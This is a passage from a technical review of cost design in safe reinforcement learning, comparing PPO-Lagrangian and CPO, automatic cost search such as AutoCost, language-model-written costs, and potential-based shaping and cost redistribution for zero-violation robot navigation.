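|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, plain rule | 1 | 0.1 | (−0.02, 0.20) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, plain rule | 10 | 1 | (−0.20, 0.02) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Adam | 1 | 1 | (−0.14, 0.14) |
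| PPO-Lagrangian, Adam | 10 | 1 | (−0.20, 0.02) |
| CPO | 1 or 10 | None | (−0.10, 0.17) |

Under the plain rule, changing the units makes an update that depended almost entirely on the reward depend almost entirely on the cost. CPO takes the same step in both cases.

The indicator of not moving away can produce far larger totals than the clipped cost. For PPO-Lagrangian, this larger scale alone could have caused the collapse in reward. For CPO, scale should have made little difference at a limit of zero, so the poor reward more likely comes from the shape of the cost.

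CPO is exactly scale-invariant only in the linearised problem. Both algorithms use a neural network to predict future costs, and a network trained at a fixed learning rate may fit larger numbers more slowly or less accurately. He and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for these predictions in all their environments. They list no learning rate or starting value for the multiplier, so readers cannot calculate how strongly the scale of the costs affected PPO-Lagrangian.

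### The multiplier at a limit of zero

PPO-Lagrangian relies on a multiplier large enough for the cost penalty to outweigh the reward gained from unsafe behaviour. The usual proof that such a multiplier is finite requires a policy π₀ whose cost is below the limit by some margin σ > 0, a condition known as strict feasibility or Slater's condition.

Let R* be the best return that any policy within the limit achieves, and let λ* be the optimal multiplier. At λ*, no policy can score more than R* on the Lagrangian objective R(π) − λ*(C(π) − d). The policy π₀ scores at least R(π₀) + λ*σ, and therefore

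λ* ≤ (R* − R(π₀)) / σ.

If π₀ lowers return by 10 units, λ* is at most 2 with a margin of 5 and at most 1,000 with a margin of 0.01. If the cost limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, the margin is zero and the bound no longer applies.

Two recent theoretical results also do not cover the setting in which He and colleagues wanted zero violation. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) assumes a strictly feasible policy and a cap on the multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) bounds its method's violations by a quantity that also requires a positive margin.

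A finite optimal multiplier can still exist without a margin. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear programme in the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair, because the objective and constraints are linear in these frequencies. Linear-programming duality then gives a finite optimal multiplier whenever the problem has a solution.

The required value also has a simple interpretation. For any fixed λ, some policy that always picks the same action in the same state is optimal, and a finite CMDP has only finitely many such policies. At a limit of zero, λ is large enough if it is at least

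(R(π) − R*) / C(π)

for every one of them that has a positive cost. This is the extra return from being unsafe, divided by the cost incurred. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra unit of return and puts the robot in a hazard for one step in every hundred episodes. Without discounting, its expected cost is 0.01, so λ must reach 100 to cancel the advantage. Rare violations can thus require very large multipliers, and they are also the violations that raise λ most slowly.

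With continuous states and actions, a finite multiplier that eliminates violations may not exist. Suppose x ≥ 0 measures how far a route cuts into a hazard, and the route earns an extra return of x and incurs a cost of x². PPO-Lagrangian then maximises x − λx², which is largest at x = 1/(2λ), so a larger λ makes the violation smaller but never eliminates it. A cost that grows with depth could behave this way if deeper routes also spend longer inside the hazard.

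He and colleagues claim that the penalty stays roughly the same under the negative limits in the AutoCost experiments. This holds for a single update, because the limit d does not appear in the policy's update direction. Over a whole run, however, a limit of −1 adds an extra η to λ at every update under the plain rule. A run of 15 million steps has 500 updates, so the total addition would be 500η, or 5 if η is 0.01 and 25 if η is 0.05. Their finding that a negative limit changed little doesn't show that negative limits can never affect a Lagrangian method, since it may reflect a low learning rate or a multiplier that was already large.

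### Errors in the cost critic

The cost gradient b depends on a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost from each state. The critic lets the learner link a violation to the actions that came before it. Tetteh and Fleming note that the critic can pass the effect of an observed collision back to earlier states.

When violations are rare, most of the critic's training examples have a cost of zero, so it can reach a small average error by predicting almost no cost anywhere. Its predictions are then too flat, and the estimated b is too short.

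In the two-parameter example, suppose the true cost gradient is (1, 0) but the critic estimates it as (0.1, 0). With an excess of 0.1, CPO calculates that it must lower the first parameter by 1, which is five times the allowed step. It therefore takes the recovery step (−0.2, 0), which is too cautious because a correct estimate would have let it gain reward. The same critic error makes PPO-Lagrangian with λ = 1 too bold, because it takes the step (−0.02, 0.20), which barely reduces the cost.

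An estimate can also point in the wrong direction. CPO's recovery step always has the maximum length, so when b is mostly noise, CPO takes a full step in a nearly random direction. In PPO-Lagrangian, a short and noisy b does little harm until λ becomes large.

When violations are rare, some batches contain none. J_c is then zero, so the plain rule leaves λ unchanged, and CPO's constraint forbids only steps that the critic predicts will raise the cost. If the critic is wrong, an update that looks safe can move the policy back towards a hazard. This may contribute to the oscillation that He and colleagues observed around a limit of zero, though their experiments did not isolate critic errors.

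A dense cost gives the critic more examples with a positive cost, which should make b more accurate for both algorithms. But a cost that is positive in many safe states also increases the excess over a limit of zero. CPO should therefore get a better gradient, but it risks endless recovery steps. For PPO-Lagrangian, the extra cost makes λ rise faster, which may help early in training and become excessive later.

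### Lag and oscillation

With a positive limit, the multiplier λ can fall as well as rise, but it does both late. Belouadah and colleagues describe unsafe behaviour while λ is too small, then excessive caution once it has grown too large. The cost then swings above and below the limit.

Control engineers know this pattern from thermostats and motors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the plain multiplier rule is an integral controller, which reacts only to the accumulated error. A PID controller adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its rate of change:

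λ = max(0, K_p e + K_i · (sum of past e) + K_d · (change in e)), where e = J_c − d.

The constants K_p, K_i and K_d set the strength of each term. In the two-parameter example, suppose the accumulated term contributes 1, K_p is 10, and the cost is constant. An excess of 0.1 gives λ = 2 and a step of (−0.18, 0.09), while an excess of 0.5 gives λ = 6 and a step of (−0.20, 0.03). PPO-Lagrangian now responds immediately to the size of the excess, much as CPO does. When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier can also fall, because the proportional term shrinks as the cost declines.

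Zhang and colleagues object that PID controllers are sensitive to their three constants and that good settings rarely carry over between tasks. They replace PID control with a form of active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) that includes it as a special case. Their controller uses a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit, so that the multiplier doesn't change too sharply in response to the high costs of early training. It also keeps a running estimate of everything else that pushes the cost up or down, including noise and changes in the policy, and uses this estimate to counteract them.

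They report reductions of up to 74% in the rate of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost on OmniSafe benchmarks. These figures concern safety throughout training more than whether the finished policy has zero violations. Their proof that ADRC lags less than integral control assumes that training is a smooth, continuous-time system with known bounds on how strongly the disturbances vary. Training a neural network on batches fits that description only roughly.

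CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds an immediate correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The effective weight on the cost becomes

λ + α(J_c − d) / |b|²,

where α is a number between 0 and 1, and |b| is the length of the cost gradient. If a small change in the policy would lower the cost a lot, the correction is weak, and if the cost barely responds, the correction is strong. Belouadah and colleagues derive it from the shortest step that returns the policy to the limit, and they report faster returns to safety than with other Lagrangian and penalty methods.

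When the cost limit is zero, CSPO's correction is as insensitive to cost scale as CPO, apart from small terms for numerical stability. Multiplying the costs by 10 makes the added weight ten times smaller and the cost gradient ten times longer, so their product is unchanged. The ordinary λ in CSPO is still sensitive to cost scale.

Yu and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that for a fixed policy, the exact solution for the multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum allowed value when the cost rises above the limit. They replace this jump with a smooth response that gives extra weight to episodes with high penalised returns, so it can begin to penalise cost before the average reaches the limit. In their experiments, the method earned competitive rewards and tracked the cost limit better.

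The smooth response suits a positive limit better than a limit of zero. In Yu and colleagues' equations, once the policy and the multiplier λ have settled, λ can be positive only if the sum of two terms is positive: the average cost minus the limit, and the average cost with the extra weights. At a limit of zero, that sum is positive only if some episodes still incur cost. So when the task rewards unsafe behaviour, a multiplier that fades as violations decrease cannot hold them at exactly zero. Yu and colleagues do not claim that it can, and their result on exact optimality assumes a limit above zero.

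Lag may also explain why CPO converged in both environments in a comparison from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, while PPO-Lagrangian converged in neither. The safety limit allowed the agent to reach an unsafe state with a probability of up to 0.5. In Colour Bomb, the agent must reach a coloured zone on a 9 × 9 grid without stepping on a bomb, and each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. In Media Streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty but must not choose the fast filling rate in more than half of its 40 steps.

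The paper's settings make lag a plausible explanation. The multiplier λ started at 10, and each batch contained 20,000 steps, so a run of a million steps had only 50 updates. With a limit of 0.5 and no negative costs, the plain rule can lower λ by at most 0.5η per update, so η would have to be at least 0.4 for λ to reach zero within 50 updates. If PPO-Lagrangian needed a multiplier much smaller than 10, the run may have ended before λ fell far enough.

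CPO had no starting multiplier to correct during training, so the comparison partly reflects the choice of 10 as the other algorithm's starting value. Runs with several starting values and learning rates would show how much of CPO's advantage remains. CPO also failed to converge in the paper's other environments, so the multiplier is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

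## The case for searching for the cost automatically

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO react differently to a cost's scale, how often it is positive, and errors in the cost critic. To write a good cost by hand, a designer would have to predict how these effects combine over hundreds of updates. Supporters of automatic search doubt that anyone can do this and propose judging each cost by the policy it produces. He et al. compare the task to writing reward functions, which also takes extensive human effort and which other researchers had already begun to automate.

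### Judging a cost by its policy

Wang and colleagues state the idea in general form as the cost design problem. It consists of a CMDP, a policy that some learning algorithm has trained on the reward and the cost, and a score F(π) for that policy. The goal is to find the cost function whose policy gets the highest score. They point out that what people want from a robot is often a statistic, such as its success rate or its number of dangerous acts, which an experimenter can count only by running the policy. For a task with a cost limit, they suggest the score

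F(π) = R(π) if C(π) ≤ d, and −n otherwise,

where n is a large number.

The learning algorithm is part of this problem, so a designer who wants one cost to work for several algorithms has to train all of them and include their results in the score.

AutoCost does this with two algorithms. Its problem has an outer and an inner level:

minimise over θ the extrinsic cost C_ex(π_θ),

where π_θ maximises R(π) subject to C_ex(π) + C_in(π; θ) ≤ d.

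Here θ stands for the parameters of the intrinsic cost. The outer level counts only the extrinsic cost, because if it counted the intrinsic cost too, the search could improve its score by shrinking that cost without making the robot safer.

The inner problem as written has no solution at a cost limit of zero, because AutoCost's intrinsic costs are always positive. In practice, π_θ is the policy a real algorithm has reached by the end of training. The search therefore tunes the cost to how an imperfect algorithm behaves, as intended, but this also makes the resulting cost depend on which algorithms the search used.

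### How AutoCost searches

Each candidate cost is a small neural network that reads eight values from the hazard lidar, passes them through four hidden units and returns a number between 0 and 1. It has 41 parameters, counting weights and biases. The search by He and colleagues used the Point robot's Goal task among hazards.

They began with 50 random networks. For each one, they trained a policy with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, then averaged the extrinsic costs of the two converged policies. They kept the five candidates (10%) with the lowest average. Once more than 10% had reached zero violation, they kept the ones with the highest reward instead. They created the next generation by either adding Gaussian noise to the survivors' parameters or multiplying them by random factors.

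No candidate in the first stage reached zero violation, but more and more did in later stages. He and colleagues named the one with the highest reward IC4SRL, for "intrinsic cost for safe RL".

The search took 54.1 hours on a 32-core processor with two graphics cards, compared with 3.8 hours for one training run in the same environment. The machine could train only half of each generation at once, so seven stages of two 3.8-hour batches account for 53.2 hours of the total. If every generation had 50 members, the search trained about 350 candidates and 700 policies. He et al. note that with enough computing power, the time would grow only with the number of stages. That addresses the objection about search time in a simulator, but few people would accept training 700 policies from scratch on a physical robot, where the hazards are real.

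A search that takes less compute might also have done well. A hand-tuned margin has one adjustable number, its width, and automatically searching over the width alone would show how much the other 40 parameters contribute.

Selecting from so many candidates also favours lucky ones. Suppose a candidate's two policies each enter a hazard in one episode out of 50, and the experimenter checks 30 episodes of each. There is about a 30% chance that neither policy enters a hazard in those episodes, so in a generation of 50 such candidates, about 15 would wrongly appear to have zero violation. Choosing the one with the highest reward among candidates that appear safe could make this worse, because a policy that passes slightly closer to hazards tends to earn more. He and colleagues partly answered this concern by training new policies with IC4SRL on five seeds, and both algorithms again reached zero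 violation on the original task.

Those new runs used CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, the same algorithms used to select IC4SRL. They show that the result was repeatable, but provide little evidence about a third algorithm. The average also hides differences between the two algorithms until both reach zero. A candidate with costs of 0 and 0.2 ties with one that has 0.1 for each, although the first already works for one algorithm and the second for neither.

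He and colleagues call the search fully automated and free of expert knowledge, but they chose its inputs themselves. To shrink the parameter space, they gave the network only the sensors related to the constraint and left out the goal lidar and motion sensors. This choice builds in the assumption that danger depends on where the hazards are. Without the motion sensors, the network also cannot distinguish a robot speeding towards a hazard from one parked in the same position.

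Without such convenient inputs, the search would be much harder. If the same network read a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, random mutations would have to search over 16,393 parameters. The AutoCost paper acknowledges that IC4SRL is tied to the features of Safety Gym, but says a designer can run AutoCost again for a new environment or algorithm. This is reasonable if a simulator and another two days of computing are available.

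### A constraint the learner never meets

When He and colleagues plotted IC4SRL for different robot positions, they found that it assigned a cost to the area next to the hazard, so the search had in effect produced a safety margin. They compare its shape to neural barrier functions, which control engineers train to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Barrier functions need labeled examples of both safe and unsafe regions. IC4SRL did not, though its search did need an extrinsic cost to count violations.

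The plot covers only position, but lidar readings also depend on which way the robot faces, so the network could in principle penalise a hazard ahead more than one behind. Plots for several headings would show whether the search found a cost that a circular margin cannot represent.

With IC4SRL, the combined cost stayed above its limit throughout training, but the extrinsic cost quickly fell to zero. The learner was under constant pressure to reduce the combined cost, and as a side effect it stopped entering hazards. He et al. conclude that a more conservative intrinsic cost is the key to zero violation.

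This pressure probably helps because the cost critic now learns which positions are closer to danger, even from a batch without violations. The cost gradient can then point away from hazards that the robot has not touched.

A negative limit also keeps CPO permanently over its limit, but gives it no information about where the hazards are. Once violations are rare, CPO must keep lowering a cost whose gradient is mostly noise. That may be one reason negative limits reduce CPO's reward so much. He et al. did not measure the gradients, so this is an inference.

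The drawback of permanent pressure is that the limit no longer determines when the learner has been cautious enough. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier keeps rising, as it does with the clipped cost, so a longer run might produce a more cautious robot. The search tuned IC4SRL for one training schedule, so a designer who changes the schedule may have to check the cost again.

IC4SRL supplements the designer's extrinsic cost rather than replacing it. When He and colleagues trained both algorithms on IC4SRL alone, the algorithms committed far fewer violations than with the extrinsic cost alone, but neither reached zero. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the search added every candidate to the extrinsic cost before evaluating it. The extrinsic cost already penalised the robot inside a hazard, so a candidate that did the same would have gained little.

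### Costs written by language models

Random mutation changes a cost without regard to its meaning. A large language model can instead read a description of the task and write the cost as code, which a person can then inspect. *EvoNav* (2026) takes this approach to rewards for robot navigation and prompts the model to combine the safety features of one parent function with the efficiency of another.

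In E2CFD, Wang and colleagues use a language model to write several candidate cost functions from a description of the task, the safety requirement, and the original reward and cost functions. They add some imperfect hand-written costs to ensure a minimum quality. A program checks the code for syntax errors, and a person rejects any function that clearly conflicts with the safety requirement.

E2CFD then trains a policy on each remaining cost for a limited number of rounds and scores the results. It combines the costs into a weighted sum,

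f = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₖfₖ,

where fᵢ is a candidate cost and sᵢ its normalised score. The language model receives this combined function and writes new candidates, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues consider evolutionary search too inefficient to apply directly to safe reinforcement learning, and they evaluate candidates early to save time.

In their tests with fixed hazards and three seeds, the best variant completed the task in every episode with a hazard exposure of 0.000 per episode, compared with 0.220 for plain PPO. It took 1.6 times as long to train as PPO. Evaluating earlier reduced the training time to 1.08 times PPO's but raised the exposure to 0.023.

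The exposure figures compare E2CFD only with unconstrained PPO. Against five constrained algorithms at a limit of zero, E2CFD came closest to zero violation on average. When hazards are fixed, however, a cost can succeed just by steering the robot away from particular places.

E2CFD adds its generated function to the reward and trains ordinary PPO, as Wang and colleagues did with their hand-designed costs, so it does not test transfer between constrained algorithms either. The function must already include the right penalty weight for PPO and for the scale of this reward. CPO would use it as a constraint, and the search did not optimize it for that use.

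Human screening also weakens the claim that the search is automatic. Wang and colleagues attribute the need for screening to incomplete prompts and hope that better prompts will reduce errors. The language model also writes the scoring function, which adds another risk. With late evaluation, one generated scoring function led to a policy that completed every task, while another led to a completion rate of 0.867. In AutoCost, the designer's extrinsic cost sets the goal of the search, but in E2CFD a poor scoring function could steer the search towards the wrong goal even if every candidate cost passed inspection.

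### Conservative costs for recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without letting it act in the environment. If the people who collected the data prevented every accident, the learner has no examples of violations. It may then treat all recorded states as equally safe, including states from which a collision is unavoidable.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PROCO. A language model receives a written safety rule, an explanation of the sensor readings, and an instruction to be more cautious than the rule. It writes a function that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. A program then tests the function on up to 100 recorded unsafe samples and on the safe data. The function must flag every unsafe sample and should flag between 10% and 30% of the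 safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the percentages flagged and tries again, up to ten times.

In one example task, coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard is unsafe. The first function used exactly that distance for hazards and a wider one for pillars, and it flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second extended the hazard distance to 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The third settled on 0.45 metres, 1.5 times the original distance. The language model tuned this safety margin in three attempts, a job that He and colleagues describe as requiring much human effort.

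Caution can be necessary even when the rule is exact. For example, one walking robot has a speed limit of about 2.34, but its sensors record the speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step. A function that set its threshold 5% below the limit still missed 2% of the unsafe samples, and one with a 10% margin missed 1%. The language model then widened the margin to 15%.

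PROCO next trains a group of models to predict how the robot moves. It starts from recorded states, adds noise to the policy's actions and predicts one step ahead. If any of the five best models predicts a state that the generated cost flags as unsafe, the step becomes an artificial example of a violation. A second network learns from these examples which states lead to danger.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They added all of PROCO to three offline learners, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC, with hard constraints, which should hold at every state. They also gave PROCO's artificial data to three learners that constrain only the expected total cost. The table gives averages over all 17 tasks, with and without PROCO.

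| Learner | Cost without | Cost with | Tasks judged safe, without | Tasks judged safe, with | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CPQ | 17.58 | 4.33 | 1 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 8.66 | 3.08 | 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| COptiDICE | 3.37 | 2.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

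PROCO lowered the average cost for all six learners, but by very different amounts. Xue and colleagues conclude that methods with hard constraints suit this setting better. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the generated cost, because the learners also differ in how they use the artificial data.

The standard for "safe" here is also much weaker than zero violation. Xue and colleagues scale the costs by 10 and accept a scaled cost of up to 1, which appears to allow a total cost of 10 per episode. For most learners, the safety gains came with large losses of reward. On the first level of the Point robot's Goal task, adding PROCO to CAPS cut the cost from 3.49 to 0.00 but also cut the reward from 0.61 to 0.02. FISOR with PROCO kept a reward of 0.35, with a cost of 0.96.

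Further tests with FISOR support using both caution and feedback. Without the instruction to be conservative, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51. Without any rounds of feedback it was 1.45, and with five rounds it was 0.90. Among the language models tested, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 gave less safe ones. Safety also dropped significantly when Xue and colleagues used the generated cost without the prediction models, so a good cost function was not enough by itself.

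PROCO takes far less compute than AutoCost's search. Ten rounds with the language model took 0.2 hours, compared with 1.88 hours to train the policy. PROCO saves compute by accepting a cost if it flags the right share of recorded data, instead of training a policy on the cost and judging the result. Xue and colleagues chose the accepted range of 10% to 30% themselves, so the designer must still guess how much caution the learner needs.

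### Warning scores from images

A vision-language model such as CLIP could supply a dense signal without anyone writing a formula. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added CLIP's score for safe driving to the reward and used its average danger score when updating PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier. They argued that CLIP could recognise danger and make the learner cautious before a collision.

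They also tried adding the danger score directly to the environment's cost, as AutoCost does with its intrinsic cost. With CPO on a racing task, this raised the share of catastrophic episodes to 20%, from 13% without CLIP. They define a catastrophe as an episode cost of more than four times the limit, or 100 in these experiments. A signal that sounds helpful to a person can evidently make a learner less safe, which supports testing costs by their results.

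Tetteh and Fleming published their first paper in June 2026. In September, they published a more careful evaluation that withdrew the claim about anticipation. Both papers compare PPO-Lagrangian with and without CLIP in the driving simulator MetaDrive, and the table gives the percentage of catastrophic episodes.

| MetaDrive setting | June, without CLIP | June, with CLIP | September, without CLIP | September, with CLIP |
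|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 35 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| Medium | 41 | 26 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Hard | 33 | 31 | 31.6 | 19.4 |

The only clear benefit was on Medium in June and on Hard in September, when Medium showed no detectable change and Easy became much worse. The 95% interval for the September reduction on Hard was 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points, based on ten seeds and 500 episodes per method. But two sets of runs with the same effective settings differed by 8.2 points on Hard, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

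The September paper also corrects the June claim that the test scenarios were new to the learner. MetaDrive picks a scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder. With 10,000 scenarios, test seeds from 10,000 upwards give scenarios 0, 1, 2 and so on, which are in the training pool, so the results measure performance on familiar roads.

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP's scores gave advance warning of collisions on the racing task by checking for changes in the 1 to 40 steps before contact. On their measure, 0.5 is no better than chance, and higher values mean that the score rises before a collision. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the danger score was on average lower before a collision. Since the multiplier term also had a negligible effect, the improvement on Hard most likely came from the reward bonus. This comparison therefore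 provides little evidence about whether a visual cost can help a constrained learner.

Some of the improvement may also have come from agents driving less. On Hard, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. On the racing task, none of the policies completed the first stage of the route, and cost closely followed the distance travelled.

Any automatic search that ranks candidates by violations can favor inactive robots. AutoCost ignores reward until more than 10% of candidates have reached zero violation, so before then a parked robot would beat one that reaches many goals and clips a single hazard. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies on imagined trajectories from a world model, uses a stricter measure of success that requires the robot to complete its task without any collision cost. A search that used this measure as its outer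 score would reject the parked robot from the first generation.

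## The case for denser costs that keep the original constraint

AutoCost and PROCO give the learner a stricter constraint than the one the designer wrote. IC4SRL, for example, adds a cost when a robot drives beside a hazard, which the extrinsic cost allows. The alternative is to make the cost easier to learn from without changing which policies satisfy the constraint. Every algorithm is then solving the same problem, and none loses reward to a restriction that the designer never intended.

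### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints to a reward without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and each step from state s to state s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof for rewards, and the same algebra works for costs. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

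γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears twice, with equal weight and opposite signs. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The shaped cost of any policy is then

C′(π) = C(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The policy does not affect where an episode starts, so shaping shifts every policy's cost by the same amount. The feasible set stays the same if the designer also moves the limit from d to d − E[Φ(s₀)]. The Lagrangian objective then stays the same for every policy and every λ, because the difference between cost and limit does not change.

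Real episodes end, and the policy influences which state they end in. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, γᵀ is about 0.00004, so the end term hardly affects a discounted total. In an undiscounted total, such as the one Ray and colleagues compare with their limit, the end term counts in full, and a policy could lower its cost just by finishing in a state with a low potential. Setting the potential after the last step to zero fixes this. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, credit a 2017 paper by Grzes with extending the theory to finite episodes.

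### Completing the signed distance cost

A natural potential for hazards is −h, where h is the distance to the nearest hazard, because −h rises as the robot approaches. Without discounting, the shaping term is then hₜ₋₁ − hₜ. This is the signed cost that failed with both algorithms in the AutoCost experiments, which used it without the extrinsic cost.

The three paths from the earlier example show the effect of restoring the missing parts. On path A, with distances of 3, 2, 0, 1 and 4, the shaping terms are 1, 2, −1 and 1. The last term is 1 instead of −3 because the potential after the final step counts as zero. All three paths start at a distance of 3, so the limit rises from 0 to 3.

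| Path | Enters the hazard? | Extrinsic indicator total | Shaping total | Combined total | Within the limit of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| B | No | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| C | No | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The combined cost rejects only the path through the hazard, exactly as the extrinsic cost does by itself.

With discounting, the correct term is hₜ₋₁ − γhₜ, which is larger than the signed cost by (1 − γ)hₜ. At a distance of 3 and γ = 0.99, the difference is only 0.03 per step, but its discounted sum over a long episode is about 3. Shaping a cost with the plain difference in distance therefore changes the constraint when the algorithm discounts.

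When layouts are random, the designer also has to estimate the average starting potential. If starting distances have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 0.09. An error of that size in the limit matters if the designer wants zero violation. The designer can avoid the estimate by adding Φ(s₀) to the first cost of each episode. Every episode's total then equals its extrinsic total, and the limit can stay at d.

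### Negative costs at a limit of zero

The shaped cost is negative on many steps that take the robot away from a hazard. Limiting the average cost to zero rules out every violation only if costs are never negative, so the shaped cost alone does not provide this guarantee. The guarantee still holds because the shaped and extrinsic costs have the same total, so the limit also applies to the extrinsic cost, which is never negative.

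No choice of potential can remove the negative values. An episode without violations has a total extrinsic cost of zero. If the dense costs must also add up to zero and none can be negative, they must all be zero. A dense cost that keeps the totals and gives any signal in a safe episode must therefore be negative somewhere in that episode. Setting the negative values to zero breaks the cancellation and turns the signed distance cost into the clipped cost, which hardly any useful policy can keep at zero.

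Constrained algorithms make different assumptions about whether costs can be negative. Achiam and colleagues allow negative costs, while Belouadah and colleagues define costs as non-negative. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) avoids the issue by shaping only the reward, which covers the target and comfort requirements, and leaving the safety requirements as unshaped constraints. This preserves the original constraint, but the learner still has to learn from the original safety signal.

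### Spreading one label over an episode

Potential-based shaping needs a designer who can write down a useful Φ. Return-equivalent redistribution can learn denser costs from data. It replaces an episode's costs with new ones that have the same total but can fall at any step. RUDDER, a 2019 method, introduced the idea for delayed rewards.

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, apply it to costs. Their method, RCI, learns from recorded episodes that a supervisor stopped at the first unsafe step. It has three stages:

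1. An episode receives a label of 1 if the supervisor stopped it and 0 otherwise. The recording ends at the stop.
2. A neural network that reads sequences learns to predict this label from the steps so far. The new cost of a step is the change in the prediction, and the last step also receives whatever the final prediction missed.
3. A constrained offline algorithm trains a policy on the new costs. Gelo and colleagues use BCQ-Lagrangian, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour and adjusts a multiplier λ.

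Suppose that two four-step episodes look alike at first, and that the supervisor stops only one of them.

| Step | Prediction, stopped episode | New cost | Prediction, safe episode | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 0.0 |

The correction in the last step makes the totals right even if the predictions are poor. From this, Gelo and colleagues prove that the feasible set is unchanged and that the Lagrangian is unchanged for every policy and every λ.

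Their proof adds up costs without discounting, but their constraint discounts them. Under discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step increases its weight. With γ = 0.99, the safe episode in the table has a discounted total of about 0.007, so it would break a limit of zero. An exact version would have to match the discounted totals.

The table also shows that a falling prediction produces a negative cost. Gelo and colleagues' definition allows the cost to be any real number, and they neither clip the negative values nor discuss them. Leaving them unclipped is right for their theorem. But every safe episode that contains any signal must include negative costs, so it matters how the cost critic handles them, and the experiments do not examine this.

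The training also departs from the theorem because the prediction depends on the whole episode so far, while the critic in RCI takes only the current state and action. If the same state and action follow two different histories, the critic can at best learn an average of their costs.

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on a simulated motorway, where coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle is unsafe, and on a robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. For each task, they recorded 5,000 episodes using policies that ignored safety. They compared RCI with training on the original stop labels, a classifier that produces dense costs without preserving the totals, and a policy that ignores cost. They report a roughly fivefold reduction in violation rates but don't say which of the three comparisons this refers to.

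On the motorway, the critic trained on the original labels predicted almost no cost except at the point of violation, even in states already dangerously close to other vehicles. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually as the vehicle approached traffic, providing an early signal that an indicator cost lacks. RCI was also less sensitive than the other two safety signals to stop labels that were up to 15 steps early or late.

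The evidence on reward is weaker. A test on the motorway found no significant difference in return between RCI and the policy that ignores cost (p = 0.35), but with only a few training runs, such a test could easily miss a moderate loss. Gelo and colleagues say other offline algorithms could replace BCQ-Lagrangian without modification, but they did not test the redistributed cost with any other algorithm.

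### Costs inferred from human judgements

Sometimes there is no extrinsic cost function to preserve, only a person who can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposed a method for this case called RLSF. An evaluator watches an episode in segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The method assumes that the designer knows the cost limit.

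Fitting these labels directly requires multiplying one probability per step, which makes the gradients vanish or explode over long segments. RLSF instead gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. In theory, the classifier's estimated probability that a state is safe equals the share of the state's appearances that fall in safe segments. If a harmless state beside a hazard appears 20 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.4, and the state receives a cost of 1 because the estimate is below 0.5.

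With enough feedback and accurate labels, RLSF can mistake safe states for unsafe ones but not the reverse. A policy that meets the limit on the inferred cost therefore also meets it on the true cost, but fewer policies meet the limit. Shorter segments reduce the error, but only single-step segments are certain to eliminate it. Chirra and colleagues also raised the limit to compensate, which improved performance on one task but gave the designer another number to tune.

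On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian reached at least about 80% of the performance of the best PPO-Lagrangian run with the true cost. On the Point robot's Goal task, with a cost limit of 40, RLSF had a return of 24.65 and a cost of 35.08, while the best run with the true cost had a return of 26.16 and a cost of 34.19.

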